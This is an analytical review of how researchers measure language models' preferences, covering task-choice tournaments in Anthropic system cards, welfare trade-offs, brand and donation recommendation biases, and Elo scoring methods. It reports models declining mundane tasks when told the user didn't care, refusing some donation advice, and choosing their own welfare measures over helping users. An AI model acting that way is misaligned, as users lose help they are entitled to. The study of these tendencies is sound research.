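The 20 models are also not independent cases, because they probably learned from much of the same text and their developers trained them for similar work as assistants. Their agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation for the contemplative tone, but it doesn't show that they prefer contemplation in general.

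Wang and colleagues' other open experiment suggests that it isn't. They told the same models, "You have some free time", and gave them a command line, web access and up to ten turns to do whatever they liked. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, or to run Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns evolve on a grid. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, often got confused by the tools and quit early. More capable models made more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65) and covered more topics in a session.

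Part of this divergence reflects ability, since a model that can't use a command line can't draw fractals with it. Part may come from how the outputs were labelled, because Wang and colleagues emphasise tone when they say that the essays converge, and activities when they say that the tool sessions diverge. The essays also differed in form, with some models writing more fiction or poetry than others. Applying the same labels to the essays and the tool sessions would show how much of the contrast is real.

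The available tools also limit what a model can choose, even when the prompt lists no options. The models Szeider tested could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but they had no web access and couldn't run programs. Szeider told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature in all three of its runs. GPT-5 and o3 always set themselves projects. In one run, o3 designed a routing algorithm based on the scent trails of ants, with an added repellent scent. Grok 4 behaved differently in each of its three runs.

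Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 are different models, so Szeider's results can't be compared directly with the tool sessions. Still, a model that can only write and take notes has fewer alternatives to writing about itself than one with a command line.

### Whether the prompt supplies the theme

Offering a model complete freedom could itself make its writing more reflective, because in the text that models learn from, people probably make that offer more often to creative writers than to people in other jobs. Wang and colleagues' essay prompt gave models "complete freedom to choose any topic, format, and style". They report no essays written under a plainer prompt, so their results can't show whether the phrase affected what the models wrote.

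Two of Tagliabue and Dung's prompts differ only in their endings, which allows a partial check of the wording's effect. "Consciousness" came up 80 times in Sonnet 4's answers to the "select anything" version and 79 times with the "complete freedom" version. For Opus 4, the count fell from 74 to 49. The word "freedom" evidently did not produce the theme of consciousness in these models, but it may have had other effects, since "meaning" rose from 18 to 41 in Opus 4's answers and "AI" fell from 78 to 39 in those of 3.7 Sonnet.

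The difference was much larger between prompts that asked what the models would *most* like to discuss and a prompt that simply invited them to talk. With the simple invitation, "consciousness" came up only 25 times for Sonnet 4 and wasn't among Opus 4's ten most common keywords. So the topics Opus 4 talked about differed from those it said it would most like to discuss. A model can answer the invitation by just starting on a topic, while the other prompts ask it to state a preference, which may lead it to think about what an AI would be expected to want. Because Opus 4's letters drew on both kinds of answer, its visits to that room can't show which kind better predicts its choices.

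Other parts of a prompt can suggest a theme. Szeider's prompt included the sentence "You exist in cycles" and described the models as designed for exploration. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about its purpose, and the operator explained that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate. The model therefore had a fairly clear indication of what the experimenter hoped to observe before it went on to study its own predictability.

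Kwon and Zou gave models neutral openings such as "Actually," and let them continue the text without inviting them to choose a topic. They also left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of what OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models wrote. Meta's Llama models leaned toward the humanities, but philosophy accounted for only 6.7 percent of their texts. Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

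These texts show what a model tends to write when it isn't answering anyone, which may have little to do with what it chooses as an assistant. When Kwon and Zou put the template back, models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. An assistant might not choose a topic unless the prompt permits it to, but the wording of that permission may influence its choice.

A researcher can test whether the prompt's wording influences the model's choice of topic by offering a free choice in several unrelated ways. One prompt could say that a company newsletter has space for 500 words on any subject, and another that a printer test needs a page of text. If the model writes about memory and stillness in both cases, the theme doesn't depend on an invitation to reflect. If it writes about office recycling for the newsletter and filler for the printer, its earlier contemplative essays were probably a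 response to the kind of writing the original prompt seemed to request.

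## Task-preference tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has tested the task preferences of its Claude models since 2025 and published the results in system cards. Wang and colleagues criticise these tests for covering few dimensions and only one family of models. Still, repeating a test on successive models could show how preferences change between versions if the tasks and scoring stayed the same, but Anthropic has changed both.

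### Claude Opus 4 and the option to do nothing

In May 2025, Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks were synthetic and varied by topic, type (such as recalling facts or creative writing), difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and expected impact (positive, neutral or negative). Some options were "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like". Others were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing" or "Discontinue this interaction".

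Anthropic calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds of comparisons and used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a neutral baseline. Without a baseline, even a model that would rather avoid all work would have a highest-rated task.

Opus 4 strongly avoided harmful tasks. It rated 87.2 percent of them below the baseline, compared with 7.9 percent of tasks with a positive impact. The lowest-rated tasks included designing a virus to cause a pandemic and sabotaging nuclear power plants. Safety training alone could produce this result, since choosing "Do nothing" over a harmful task amounts to refusing it.

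The model's other preferences were weaker. It favoured free choice over prescribed tasks and leaned toward easier tasks, but had no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. Anthropic suggests that the preference for free choice may mean the model values autonomy. But "Do anything you like" is also an easy task, since a model can complete it with a single sentence, so both findings may reflect a preference for easy tasks.

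About 90 percent of the positive and neutral tasks scored above the baseline. Anthropic took this as a sign that most everyday use suits the model's preferences, because users seldom make harmful requests. That conclusion depends on how closely the synthetic tasks resemble what users ask for. The highest-rated tasks included requests for a time traveller's monologue and a whimsical deep-sea creature, which are unlikely to be typical.

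Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, preferred only 70.2 percent of non-harmful tasks to the opt-out baseline, according to *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary that quotes the model's card. Anthropic says this may mean that Sonnet 4.5 had a weaker preference for engaging in tasks. But the share also falls if a model becomes more willing to opt out, for instance because it treats "Do nothing" as an instruction to obey.

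An independent follow-up used the ten example tasks that Anthropic had published, the five highest-rated and the five lowest, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The experimenter offered them in pairs to Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini but didn't tell the models to complete the tasks they chose, so the test measured stated preferences. With the opt-out task set to zero, each task's score had the same sign in both models, whether they answered in free text or in a fixed format. The size of the scores differed substantially between formats, partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer in free text.

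The experimenter also had models choose between sequences of tasks, such as one pair of tasks or another pair. If a model values tasks independently, a sequence's score should be close to the sum of its tasks' scores. The sequence scores were clearly correlated with these sums but didn't match them. Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing, yet it rated doing nothing above sequences of those same tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems, because half of the ten published tasks were extremely harmful. A simple aversion to harm would produce this correlation even if the model had no preferences among the other tasks.

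### A larger test for Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic used a new set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. It based 3,170 of them on categories of real use. The other 430 were unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore topics of its choice. The model again had to complete the task it preferred. Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar results so far. If every task appears once per round, this gives 90,000 comparisons, or about 1.4 percent of the possible pairs.

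A language model also scored every task on seven dimensions. The scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted which tasks the models chose. Mythos Preview's ratings correlated with difficulty more strongly than the other models' ratings did. It was also the only model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency, meaning freedom to decide what to do.

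But difficulty scores correlated at 0.83 with complexity and 0.76 with novelty, which made difficulty hard to separate from those properties. Anthropic therefore interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. A follow-up experiment supports this interpretation. Mythos Preview liked inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems as much as it liked inventing languages. When Anthropic reduced the language task to writing a simple vocabulary list, the model chose it much less often.

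Anthropic then reworded the prompt to see whether the ranking depended on the wording. One version was more casual and didn't ask the model to do the task it chose. Another described a shared queue in which other agents would do whatever was left over. A third asked for the most enjoyable task, and a fourth for the most engaging. Correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. This suggests that having to do the work makes only a modest difference to the ranking, which helps with a question Wang and colleagues left open. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the casual version also changed the wording.

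Asking for the most *helpful* task changed the ranking much more. The new ranking correlated with the model's ordinary ranking at only 0.48, so Mythos Preview wasn't simply choosing the tasks it judged most helpful. In one example, it chose developing an art installation about animal senses over developing a low-cost water filter, although it judged the filter more useful. Both tasks were among Opus 4's five highest-rated.

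Anthropic also measured internal activity linked to emotion concepts just before the models replied. Activity for high-arousal concepts such as "ecstatic" and "alarmed" tended to be higher for preferred tasks, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43 across four models. Whether the concepts were pleasant or unpleasant had no consistent relation to preference. The pattern fits greater engagement with preferred tasks better than enjoyment of them, but it doesn't show that the models feel either.

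A separate assessment in the same card casts some doubt on the preference for difficult tasks. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, tested two versions of Mythos Preview saved during training. The model's stated preferences were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Eleos used earlier versions of the model and its own test, which may explain the disagreement with Anthropic's tournament. Until someone runs both tests on the same model and tasks, the preference for difficulty is much less certain than the aversion to harm.

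Eleos also found a preference that a forced choice between two tasks could miss. Mythos Preview wrote upbeat corporate messages without protest when told to, but when told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones.

### Changing one property at a time

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, added a test that better separates difficulty from the properties that usually accompany it. Anthropic wrote families of tasks that varied in one property, such as difficulty, and kept the rest of the request the same. It then compared every version of each task with a fixed set of reference tasks.

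The result is a preference slope, the average change in how often a task beats the reference tasks when the property rises by one unit. For example, if a task's versions at difficulty levels 1, 2 and 3 won 40, 50 and 60 percent of their comparisons, the slope would be 10 percentage points per level.

Mythos 5 had the most positive slopes of any model tested for difficulty, benefit and generativity (how much a task calls for invention rather than retrieving information). Aversion to harm was the largest effect that was consistent across models. Comparing slopes for different properties is risky, though, because one step in harm is not necessarily equivalent to one step in difficulty.

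A slope also doesn't show the shape of the preference. Every model's preference rose with difficulty at first and then fell for the hardest tasks, so a model that strongly preferred moderately difficult tasks could have a slope near zero.

The same shape could explain why Opus 4 seemed to prefer easier tasks while later models preferred harder ones. If Opus 4's test contained many tasks beyond the peak of the curve, harder tasks would have scored lower. The later set, based mostly on everyday use, may have contained more tasks below the peak. Opus 4's preferences may also have differed, but we can't tell from results on two different task sets.

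| Model | Task set | Measure | Result for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Synthetic tasks in three difficulty levels | Elo ratings compared with opting out | Weak preference for easier tasks |
| Mythos Preview | 3,600 tasks, mostly based on real use | Elo ratings compared with a model's scores for each task | Strongest correlation with difficulty of the models tested |
| Mythos 5 | 3,600 tasks, plus task families | Elo ratings and preference slopes | Steepest slope of the models tested, with a fall for the hardest tasks |
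| Sonnet 5 | 3,600 tasks, plus task families | Elo ratings and preference slopes | Preference for a middle level |

Comparisons within one card are safer because Anthropic tested several models in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks after the card for Mythos 5, used the same two methods. Sonnet 5 avoided harmful tasks slightly less than other recent models, and it most favoured tasks with large benefits or high stakes. Earlier models chose tasks less often when the request was insulting, but Sonnet 5 did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes the model's welfare results as broadly similar to those of other recent models.

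### Welfare measures against helpfulness

In another part of the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic asked the model to choose between a change to its own circumstances and a situation in which it was helpful or prevented harm. The model had suggested the changes itself, and they included having more input into its training. Its choices are stated preferences, since Anthropic didn't put the chosen options into effect.

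When the question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team, Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure 83 percent of the time over saving a user several hours of work. Opus 4.6 did so 80 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 45 percent of the time. When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as an insult to one person, Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure only 12 percent of the time.

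The wording of the question strongly affected these rates. When the question didn't mention the welfare team, Mythos Preview chose welfare over minor helpfulness 59 percent of the time. Adding a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare also changed the rate. Anthropic gives two figures for the welfare-team wording, 83 percent in one passage and 91 percent in another. The 91 percent is probably for the version with the note about training, because the other models chose welfare most often with that version.

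Mythos Preview answered consistently within each version. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, changing the phrasing and the order of the options, and the model departed from its most common answer only 8 percent of the time. But the shift from 59 to 83 percent shows that consistency across paraphrases doesn't rule out a large effect from who seems to be asking.

On average, five models chose forming lasting relationships over minor helpfulness 88 percent of the time, more often than any other measure. They chose the ability to end interactions least often, at 23 percent. Anthropic had already let some models end abusive conversations, citing Opus 4's aversion to harmful tasks as part of its explanation. Evidently, a model can be strongly averse to harm without placing much value on being able to leave, perhaps because it can already refuse.

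Anthropic also changed this test for Mythos 5. It asked about measures that would affect only the current conversation's copy of the model and measures that would affect all copies, and it used a wider range of benefits and harms. When the alternative was the highest level of helpfulness, Mythos 5 chose the welfare measure in 9 percent of cases that concerned one copy and 24 percent of those that concerned all copies. These figures can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 83 percent, because in that test the alternative to the welfare measure was only minor help. On the new test, however, Mythos 5 chose welfare less often than Mythos Preview and recent Opus models did.

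Even these choices didn't always put the model's own welfare first. In 73 percent of the responses where Mythos 5 chose a welfare measure, it argued that the measure would benefit users. When Anthropic excluded all responses with this reasoning, the rate at which the model chose welfare over helpfulness fell by 14 percentage points. Anthropic found such reasoning much less often in Sonnet 5, which was among the models that gave up helpfulness most often. Sonnet 5 most often chose not having to make the final decision in high-stakes situations.

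### Whether training supplied the answers

In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them, though he doesn't claim to know how this came about. In a later post, *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he warns against optimising for the welfare that any mind expresses. A model trained to sound content will sound content whatever its actual state, if it has one.

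There is good evidence that training affects the interviews. Anthropic estimated which training examples contributed to Mythos Preview's statements of uncertainty about its own experience. The estimates often pointed to examples written to shape the model's character, specifically ones about uncertainty over consciousness. Versions of Mythos 5 saved during training raised the problem themselves when Anthropic interviewed them. They said they couldn't separate genuine acceptance of their circumstances from acceptance that training had produced, though training may have produced that answer too.

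The objection also applies to the welfare trade-offs, though less directly. Those questions refer to Anthropic's treatment of the model, and mentioning the welfare team changes the answers. The trade-offs also compare a preference of uncertain origin with helpfulness and harmlessness, which Anthropic deliberately trains into the model.

It applies least to choices between ordinary tasks. Training a model to speak calmly about its own future gives it no obvious reason to choose a graph-colouring problem over fixing a broken web page. If training had taught Mythos Preview one set of answers for both its statements and its choices, what it said about harmless tasks should have predicted its choices better than it did in Eleos's results.

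Other kinds of training can still affect task choices. For instance, training a model to be curious could make it prefer novel problems. That would be a preference, but it wouldn't be independent of what the developer wanted. Anthropic could learn more about these effects by giving the same task pairs to versions of a model saved before and after each training stage.

Tasks about AI introspection are the most vulnerable to the objection. They were among the highest-rated for Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. One of Mythos Preview's favourites was to describe, in the first person, its closest equivalent to having a word on the tip of the tongue. Such a task is much like a welfare interview, so a model may choose it because it has learned to talk about its inner states in interviews.

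## Asking a model for recommendations

A model's recommendation can reflect its guess about the user's taste as well as its own preference, a problem that doesn't arise when the model picks a task to do itself. The model may also recommend an item because it is better or more famous than the alternatives. Researchers still use recommendation prompts because people often ask models for advice, and any preference that affects the advice also affects the people who ask for it.

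Popularity is the easiest of these influences to check. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. One version of the prompt told the model to name a brand, another told it to choose one, and a third asked it to recommend one. In a fourth, the model made its recommendations and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | How often a model gave the brand it usually named | Categories (out of 42) in which the most common brand changed |
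|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | – |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

The brands the model named were market leaders, while most of the ones it picked had a smaller or more specialist following. For example, it named Nike, Chrome and Google but picked Brooks, Firefox and DuckDuckGo. Fame therefore explains many of the names but not the picks. The picks might reflect a guess about the user, since people who want advice about running shoes have probably heard of Nike already.

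But a similar shift occurred in questions that involved no user. When told to choose a sauce, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent before its training as an assistant and 67 percent after preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better. The probability of the picked brands also rose at this stage, by 11 to 24 percentage points in three open models. Yet in 260,000 pairs of answers from the training data, Parikh found only three in which the better answer recommended the brand that models later picked. Parikh suspects that the models absorbed a general taste from the other models that judged the answers. If so, a model's recommendations partly reflect a disposition that affects its response to any request for a judgment.

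### Separating the preference from the guess

A researcher can look for the user's influence on recommendations by asking the same question with and without a description of the user. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) provides a template. It lists 150 items in a generic prompt and asks which ones the model would recommend experiencing next. Its personalised prompt adds a summary of a person and an instruction to think carefully about what fits that person. Adding only the summary would better isolate its effect.

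If a prompt doesn't describe the user, the model can still assume a typical one, so it is more informative to describe very different users and see what stays the same. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) prepared 207 questions on each of ten topics, phrased as nine kinds of user might ask them, including users who were short of money and users who cared about the environment. On average, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each included their favourite brand or place among their first five recommendations in 70 to 76 percent of answers.

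This persistence makes it less likely that the recommendations reflect a guess about the user, but the favourites could still be the best or most famous options. Rienecker and colleagues compared the answers with market data and found that the models favoured American companies more than sales would suggest. Tesla was every model's favourite electric car maker, although BYD sells the most worldwide. But all the questions were in English, so the answers may reflect an assumption that the user lives in a country where Teslas are easier to buy. Appearing in a list of five is also weak evidence of preference. GPT-4o included Nike in 86 percent of its answers about running shoes, but Brooks was the most common single pick in Parikh's test.

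A model can also treat its guess about the user as a requirement, even though the user never stated it. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) distinguishes between what the user said, what the model assumed, which products it considered and which one it chose. If a user mentions harsh winters, for example, the model may assume they need all-wheel drive and rule out every car without it. Its final choice then reflects that assumption as much as any preference among cars. A researcher can look for such assumptions by having the model list the user's needs first, though this may change the recommendation.

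Hallak and colleagues also tested whether models would choose the same car again in a direct comparison. In a new conversation, they showed each model the car it had recommended and one that Reddit users had mentioned, without saying where either suggestion came from. They also ran each comparison with the order reversed. Six models chose the Reddit car in both orders in only 1.9 to 6.5 percent of cases, and five of those six chose their own earlier recommendation in both orders at least 78 percent of the time. The recommendations were therefore fairly stable, although stable judgments about which car was better would produce the same result.

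A researcher can control for quality by giving the options identical specifications. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, listed one real skincare brand with nine invented ones and gave all ten the same price, rating and description. Three commercial models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to be chosen half the time. Across their trials, brand accounted for 1.2 percent of the variation in rankings, while price, ratings and reviews accounted for 82.4 percent. Those shares depend on how much the products differed, so a test with smaller differences in rating would have given brand a larger share.

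Products with identical specifications can still differ in ways that matter to a buyer. A known brand has a reputation that isn't in the listing, and a careful human adviser might recommend it for that reason. To measure a preference between brands, the researcher needs options that are equally well known and have the same specifications.

A researcher should also ask for both a single pick and an allocation, such as a division of money among the options. A model that would split $100 between two charities as $51 and $49 makes the same single pick as one that would split it as $99 and $1. Finally, she should record refusals. When Parikh asked models outright which brand they would pick, without requiring the reply to be only a name, 58 percent of the replies named no brand. If a researcher discards such replies, her results cover only the questions that models answer.

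### Donation advice from five models

In February 2026, Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a study that used single picks, an allocation and refusals. They tested five unnamed models from two providers on 72 possible donation recipients. To measure preferences, they had each model compare all 2,556 pairs of recipients five times, alternating the order, and rank 36 of the recipients directly. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, and neither was simply alphabetical.

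The models then gave advice in separate conversations. In one scenario, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The scores from these answers correlated with the preference scores at 0.94 to 0.98. In another, a user who had won $100,000 wanted to divide it among 36 recipients, and the correlations were 0.80 for one model and 0.90 or 0.91 for the others.

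These figures are weaker evidence than they look that models' preferences shape their advice, because the models were asked for nearly the same thing in the different prompts. In the preference prompt, the model had to select the recipient with "the most positive impact on the world", and in the direct ranking it had to start with the recipient that was best for the world. The user with $100,000 wanted to give more to "more useful" recipients. A model could have answered all of these by judging how much good each recipient does, without favouring any of them for another reason. The $1,000 prompt didn't mention impact, but impact is an obvious reason to choose one donation over another.

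The correlations for the $1,000 advice also suggest that "prefer" and "recommend" amounted to the same question. The preference scores agreed with this advice more closely than the two measurements of preference agreed with each other, though this comparison is rough because those two measurements were compared on only half the recipients. Still, the high correlations mainly show that each model's judgment of the recipients was stable, and they are weak evidence that one disposition influenced a different behaviour.

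The prompts for pairs also shared a sentence acknowledging that the choice was subjective and asking for a reasonable answer anyway. Slama and colleagues included it to reduce refusals, but note that it may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences when advising the user. Without it, a user may get a refusal instead. The $100,000 prompt asked for a different amount for each recipient, so a model that rated two of them equally couldn't show it.

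To separate a model's preferences from its recommendations, a researcher could ask which donation recipient the model would rather write a newsletter for, and have it write the newsletter. She could then test whether these choices predict the model's donation advice among recipients it judges equally useful. She could also have the user state an aim other than doing the most good, such as supporting the user's home town, and check whether the advice follows that aim.

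The refusals are better evidence of a preference that affects behaviour, because the prompts didn't ask the models to be more willing to discuss some recipients than others. In the main tests, the team had nearly eliminated refusals by making each reply begin with a statement of compliance. They then repeated the $1,000 test without this statement, sending each request until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the request involved recipients they had ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When both recipients in a pair were ranked low, the models refused more often than the separate effects would predict.

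Even so, a preference may not be the cause. Controversial recipients could score low on impact and also prompt refusals because models are trained to stay neutral. Three of the models gave reasons that fit this explanation, citing neutrality in 27 to 30 percent of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients but in only 1 or 2 percent involving the most-preferred quarter. Another model cited neutrality in most of its refusals whatever the recipient. Comparing equally controversial recipients would show how much of the pattern remains. In the same study, preferences had mixed effects on the accuracy of models' answers and no detectable effect on longer tasks.

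### How much a hotel view is worth

Donation prompts make it hard to separate what a model prefers from what it thinks is good for the world. Hotel choices avoid most of that problem, since few people would think a room's view matters to the wider world. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much models would pay for room features by having them choose rooms for a user.

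The researchers told the model that the user relied on it for all decisions, described two hotel rooms and required it to answer A or B. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible combinations of these features to create 240 choices and presented each pair in both orders.

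They then fitted a utility U to each room, which is a weighted sum of its features and price. The weights were those that best predicted the model's choices under this formula:

P(A) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B))

The formula also included a constant for any tendency to favour A or B regardless of the rooms. The willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed because a higher price makes a room less attractive. For example, if club access raises a room's utility by 0.6 and every extra HK$100 lowers it by 0.1, club access is worth HK$600.

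The table shows estimates averaged over the two orders. The last column comes from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan, which used the same features.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$352 | HK$240 | HK$252 | HK$771 |
| Each higher floor | HK$18 | HK$7 | HK$11 | HK$22 |
| Club access | HK$1,701 | HK$1,411 | HK$787 | HK$437 |
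| Beer and wine in the minibar | HK$421 | HK$258 | HK$161 | HK$226 |
| Guest smartphone | HK$1,273 | HK$378 | HK$159 | HK$164 |
| Refundable booking | HK$1,425 | HK$730 | HK$421 | HK$122 |

All three models valued club access and refundable bookings more than people did, and the view less. Some estimates were unstable. Llama's value for the view was HK$511 in one order and HK$193 in the other. The description of the club was also unusually detailed, and shortening it roughly halved the club's estimated value in every model. The team also tried four smaller models, one of which always chose the first room, but left them out because their choices didn't yield sensible estimates.

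Describing the user changed the estimates far more than reversing the order did. When the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and GPT-4o's value for club access fell to HK$160. When the user was on a business trip paid for by their company, GPT-4o's value rose to HK$12,730 and Gemini's to HK$92,562. Gemini's figure is about 29 times the price of the most expensive room, so it can't be a realistic price for breakfast and cocktails. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the weight a model gives to price, so it becomes very large when that weight is very small, which is reasonable when someone else is paying.

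These shifts show how the models respond to the imagined user. The estimates made without a description are harder to attribute. They probably reflect what the model assumes an unknown traveller wants, rather than its own liking for hotel clubs, since it was choosing for someone else. The differences between models come from the models themselves, because all three read the same prompts. Llama and Gemini had no information about the user that could explain why one valued the smartphone at eight times as much as the other.

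### Values in everyday tasks

Other requests give a model room to favour a value that nobody mentioned, such as privacy or protecting the environment. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 such tasks to six models and to 100 crowdworkers in the United States. Each model did every task 100 times, mostly in August and September 2024, so the results describe older models. On 21 of the tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. The table shows four examples.

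| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50 instead of at a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100%, the other five at most 5% |
| Buy a battery for $15 from a shop that doesn't sell user data, instead of for $12.50 from one that does | 70% | All six 100% |
| Choose the flight with the lowest emissions, at a higher price | 28% | From 0% to about 50% |
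| Suggest English as a Spanish speaker's next language | 56% | All six 0% |

In the battery task, the models could have chosen the more private shop more often than people did without valuing privacy more. The 70 percent is the share of individuals who chose privacy, while the 100 percent is the share of a single model's repeated answers that did. If a model has no information about its user, it can suit the most users by always recommending what most people prefer, which here is the more private shop.

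The fruit basket is an exception, because five of the models went against the majority of participants. Those models may have preferred to save money. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, and Arunasalam and colleagues acknowledge that people may have chosen whatever looked most ethical. The five models' choice could still match what shoppers would choose if they had to pay. The order of the options may also have affected the result, since all six models chose quite differently when the team reordered the options in tasks of this kind.

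In the language task, the models may have suggested Portuguese or French because they reasonably inferred from the English prompt that the user already knew English. A researcher could check this by adding to the prompt that the learner speaks only Spanish.

The team added this kind of context to a restaurant tipping task. In the original version, people tipped an average of 19.1 percent, while the models' averages ranged from 9.0 to 18.9 percent. When the prompt specified Japan, where people consider tipping rude, the models tipped only slightly less. A guess about the user doesn't explain this result well, because the prompt gave the models the information they needed to guess correctly. The models seem to have tipped by default and largely kept doing so when it no longer suited the user.

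## Turning choices into preference scores

Once a researcher has collected a model's choices, she could simply count how often each option won. But the count is misleading if the options faced different opponents, because beating a popular task is stronger evidence of a preference than beating an unpopular one. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by working out all the scores together, using this formula:

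P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of options A and B. If they are equal, the probability is 50 percent. The gap between them, s_A − s_B, is the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that the model picks A over B, so a gap of 1.10 means the model picks A about three times for every time it picks B. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

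Multiplying the scores by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points. The odds of choosing one option over another are then 10^(lead/400), where the lead is the first option's score minus the second's. A lead of 600 points gives odds of 10^1.5, or about 32 to 1, which is a 97 percent chance. Leads of 100, 200 and 400 points give chances of 64, 76 and 91 percent.

This formula doesn't allow for position bias, so Wang and colleagues added a term, a, for the advantage of the option listed first:

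P(A when listed first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + a))

P(A when listed second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B − a))

If a is negative, the model favours the option listed second.

### A worked example

Suppose the researcher shows a model the same hard and easy problem 200 times. The model picks the hard one in 90 of the 100 trials that list it first and in 60 of the 100 that list it second. The log-odds are ln(90/10) = 2.20 and ln(60/40) = 0.41. Listing the hard problem first adds the position effect to the preference, and listing it second subtracts it, so she can separate the two:

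- Preference: (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 = 1.30, or 226 Elo points. Without position bias, the model would pick the hard problem 79 percent of the time.
- Position effect: (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.90, or 156 Elo points in favour of the problem listed first.

She would have reported a lead of 382 points if she had always listed the hard problem first, and 70 if she had always listed it second. Both results would have correctly shown that the model preferred the hard problem, but only because the preference was larger than the position effect. If the hard problem's true lead were 100 points, the model would pick it 42 percent of the time when it was listed second, and she would wrongly conclude that the model preferred the easy one.

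The estimate of 226 points is also uncertain. With 100 trials in each order, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 160 to 290 points. The interval accounts only for randomness in the model's answers to this pair, not for how the result might differ with other hard and easy problems.

She could instead pool the two orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, which gives 150 choices out of 200, or 75 percent. This is close to 79 percent because the position effect is moderate. Some models have a much larger one, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1, in the experiment on occupational tasks. With that bias, a problem with a true lead of 226 points would win almost every trial when listed first and about 1 percent when listed second. The pooled figure would be 51 percent, which looks like indifference. She can use pooling to describe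 what the model does when the order varies, and the position term to estimate what it would do if order made no difference.

Researchers have to estimate the position effect separately for each experiment because its direction can change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points when choosing between questions, but the first by 196 points when choosing between occupational tasks. The position effect averaged about 100 points in both experiments for models that could reason before answering, compared with 230 for questions and 417 for occupational tasks for models that answered immediately.

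A single position term assumes that position affects every pair equally, which may not be true. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had 12 models choose between investments and found that moving an option could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another could also change the strength of the preference between the original two. The models' rankings were more stable than the gaps between options, so a researcher can trust the order of her scores more than the exact distances between them.

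The gaps also depend on temperature. If a model answers with a single letter, the log-odds equal the difference between its internal scores for the two letters, divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every lead. The hard problem's lead of 226 points would become 452, and its chance of winning would rise from 79 to 93 percent, even though the model was the same. Elo points from studies that used different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

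### Checking the scores

Even random choices can be turned into preference scores. A researcher can test the scores by hiding some of the pairs, calculating scores from the rest, and checking how well they predict the hidden choices. With 60 problems, she might hide 354 of the 1,770 pairs. She has to hide every trial of a pair, in both orders, or she will be calculating the scores partly from the choices she wants to predict.

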